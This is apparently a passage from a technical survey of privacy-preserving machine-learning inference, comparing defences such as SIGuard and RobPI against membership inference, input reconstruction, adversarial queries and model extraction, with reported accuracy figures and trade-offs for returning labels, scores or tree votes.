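SIGuard changes the scores before the client sees them. Three servers hold the model and the raw scores as secret shares. They also hold a small classifier that imitates a membership attacker. Working under secret-sharing, the servers repeatedly adjust noise added to the scores to meet three goals: the classifier's output should favor neither "member" nor "non-member", the top label should stay the same and the scores should change little.

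SIGuard is based on MemGuard, an existing defence that stops adjusting the noise once it meets its goals. Wang and colleagues found that the number of steps depended on whether a record was in the training data. A server could count the steps and tell a colluding client, so SIGuard always runs the same number. They also cut the number of steps in each round from 300 to 10 to save time.

Over a fast local connection, SIGuard adds about 1.1 seconds to the 3.29 seconds that inference takes for ResNet34, an image network, on CIFAR-10. With a 20-millisecond delay between servers, SIGuard alone takes 126 seconds because the servers exchange so many messages.

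Its accuracy on labels was 90.70 percent with and without the defence. But the protection varied widely between attacks:

| Attack | Dataset | Correct without SIGuard | Correct with SIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | Location30 | 98.93% | 51.86% |
| Shadow models | CIFAR-10 | 57.60% | 50.30% |
| Confidence threshold | CIFAR-100 | 73.00% | 67.10% |
| LiRA | CIFAR-10 | 61.95% | 44.05% |
| LiRA | Texas100 | 72.70% | 72.55% |

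LiRA, a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a given record, was almost as accurate with SIGuard as without it on Texas100, a dataset of hospital records. The 44.05 percent attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 also overstates the protection, because an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 55.95 percent of the time. SIGuard was better at preventing confident identifications. On Location30, when LiRA mislabeled only 0.1 percent of non-members as members, it correctly identified nearly 10 percent of members without SIGuard and less than 1 percent with it.

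Wang and colleagues state that SIGuard doesn't defend against model extraction, data reconstruction or membership attacks that use only labels. SIGuard also distorts confidence scores, which they argue clients need to decide when a person should review a result. Label accuracy doesn't measure this distortion.

The company could instead protect members during training, which works with any encrypted system but usually lowers accuracy. A method called HAMP reduced the shadow-model attack to 50 percent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.70 to 87.20 percent. Differentially private training offers a formal guarantee, but in a separate comparison it cut accuracy from 88.73 to 44.36 percent with the settings that Wang and colleagues used.

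### Working back to the input

Sometimes the model owner receives the answer, as in the authentication protocol for stolen phones, which puts the private input at risk. Suppose the company runs the four-feature model and sees a score of 29. If it already knows that the first three features are 3, 1 and 0, it can subtract their contribution and the bias to get 29 − 21 = 8. The fourth weight is 4, so the missing feature is 2. Wu, Cui and colleagues call this attribute inference and cite a study in which researchers inferred patients' genotypes from partial medical records and a model trained on similar records.

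A server may be able to reconstruct an input without seeing any answer. Moran and Juvekar (2019), in *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures*, consider an attacker who can add chosen noise to an encrypted image and detect only whether the top class changes. The attacker might infer a change from what the client does next.

In one attack, the attacker picks 100 random noise patterns and measures how much of each it has to add to an image before the predicted class changes. These 100 distances form a fingerprint of the image. The attacker computes the same fingerprints for images it can see and trains a second network to turn fingerprints back into images. On handwritten digits, the reconstructions showed the right digit and its slant, curvature and stroke width.

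This method would reveal much less from a linear model. Suppose a patient's score is 17 and the label changes at 20. To change the label, the server has to add 1.5 to the first feature, which has a weight of 2, or 0.6 to the second, which has a weight of 5. Both changes raise the score by 3, so each measurement reveals only that the score is 17. A neural network's boundary bends, so measurements in different directions can reveal different things about the input.

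Moran and Juvekar describe their results as preliminary, and their attacker had the model's own training data. The attack would also need many reactions from the client. If each distance took ten tries, the server would have to run the model 1,000 times on altered versions of one image. A client could stop the attack by accepting only one answer per record or by requiring proof that the server used the original ciphertext.

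### RobPI

*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) defends against a different use of answers, in which a client tries to make the model err. For example, someone might alter a photograph slightly so that a face recognition system identifies them as an administrator. The client makes a small change to the image, then keeps it if the scores move in the right direction and reverses it if they don't.

Without a defence, this search made the model classify 94.22 percent of CIFAR-10 images as the attacker's target class, using about 200 queries on average. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would therefore not stop it.

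RobPI adds random noise to the final scores, and in some versions to earlier features, so that the client misjudges which changes help. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the chance that it reverses a comparison between two scores that differ by g is:

½ − ½ · erf(g / 2σ)

erf is the Gaussian error function. Xue and colleagues use σ = 0.1. If one step of the attack changes a score by 0.05, the noise misleads the client 36 percent of the time. If the top two classes are 0.5 apart, less than the usual gap on CIFAR-10, the noise swaps them only 0.02 percent of the time.

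Xue and colleagues also train the model with noise so that it tolerates more noise. With this training, 91.88 percent of attacks aimed at a particular class failed. The abstract wrongly describes this figure as a reduction in the attack's success rate. When the attacker would accept any wrong answer, 63.36 percent of attacks failed. The model's accuracy on normal images was 74.55 percent. Xue and colleagues don't report its accuracy without a defence, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces accuracy.

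A client can weaken the defence by repeating each query and averaging the scores. With three repeats, and still only about 300 queries in total, the share of targeted attacks that failed dropped to 83.52 percent. Xue and colleagues responded by changing the noise's average from 0 to 3, which raised the share to 90.74 percent. It is hard to see why this works, because the client compares two averages, so a constant shift cancels out.

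These tests don't measure model extraction, membership inference or input reconstruction. Noisy scores would make the equations for a linear model less exact, but a client could average the scores too.

### Labels, scores and votes

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) ranks raw scores as the most revealing kind of answer and a single label as the least. A decision forest can also return each tree's vote, and COPSE reveals more by showing which leaf each tree reached.

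A client that sees which leaf each query reaches can recover all five thresholds of the example tree in about 40 queries, or about eight for each 8-bit threshold. It sets x to 0 and varies y, and the leaf changes when y rises above 1, 3 and 7. It then sets y to 0 and varies x, and the leaf changes when x rises above 6 and 8. A client that saw only labels could never find the threshold of 8, because the leaves on both sides mean "healthy", but it wouldn't need that threshold to copy the tree's answers.

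If a forest returns each tree's vote, the client can study each tree separately instead of working out how they combine. The share of trees that agree is also a rough confidence score, which might help with membership inference.

| Released | Risk to the company | Risk to people in the training data | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Clients can copy small models, but known attacks on deep networks need billions of queries | Label-only membership attacks | Can't tell a close decision from a clear one |
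| Scores | Clients can copy models with far fewer queries | The strongest membership attacks | Can send uncertain cases for review |
| Each tree's vote | Clients can copy the trees one at a time | Vote shares may reveal membership | Can see how many trees agree |

The company decides what to release, but others bear some of the risk. If it returns scores to make its service more useful, the people in its training data, who take no part in the protocol, lose some privacy. If it returns only labels, the hospital may treat an uncertain diagnosis as a firm one.
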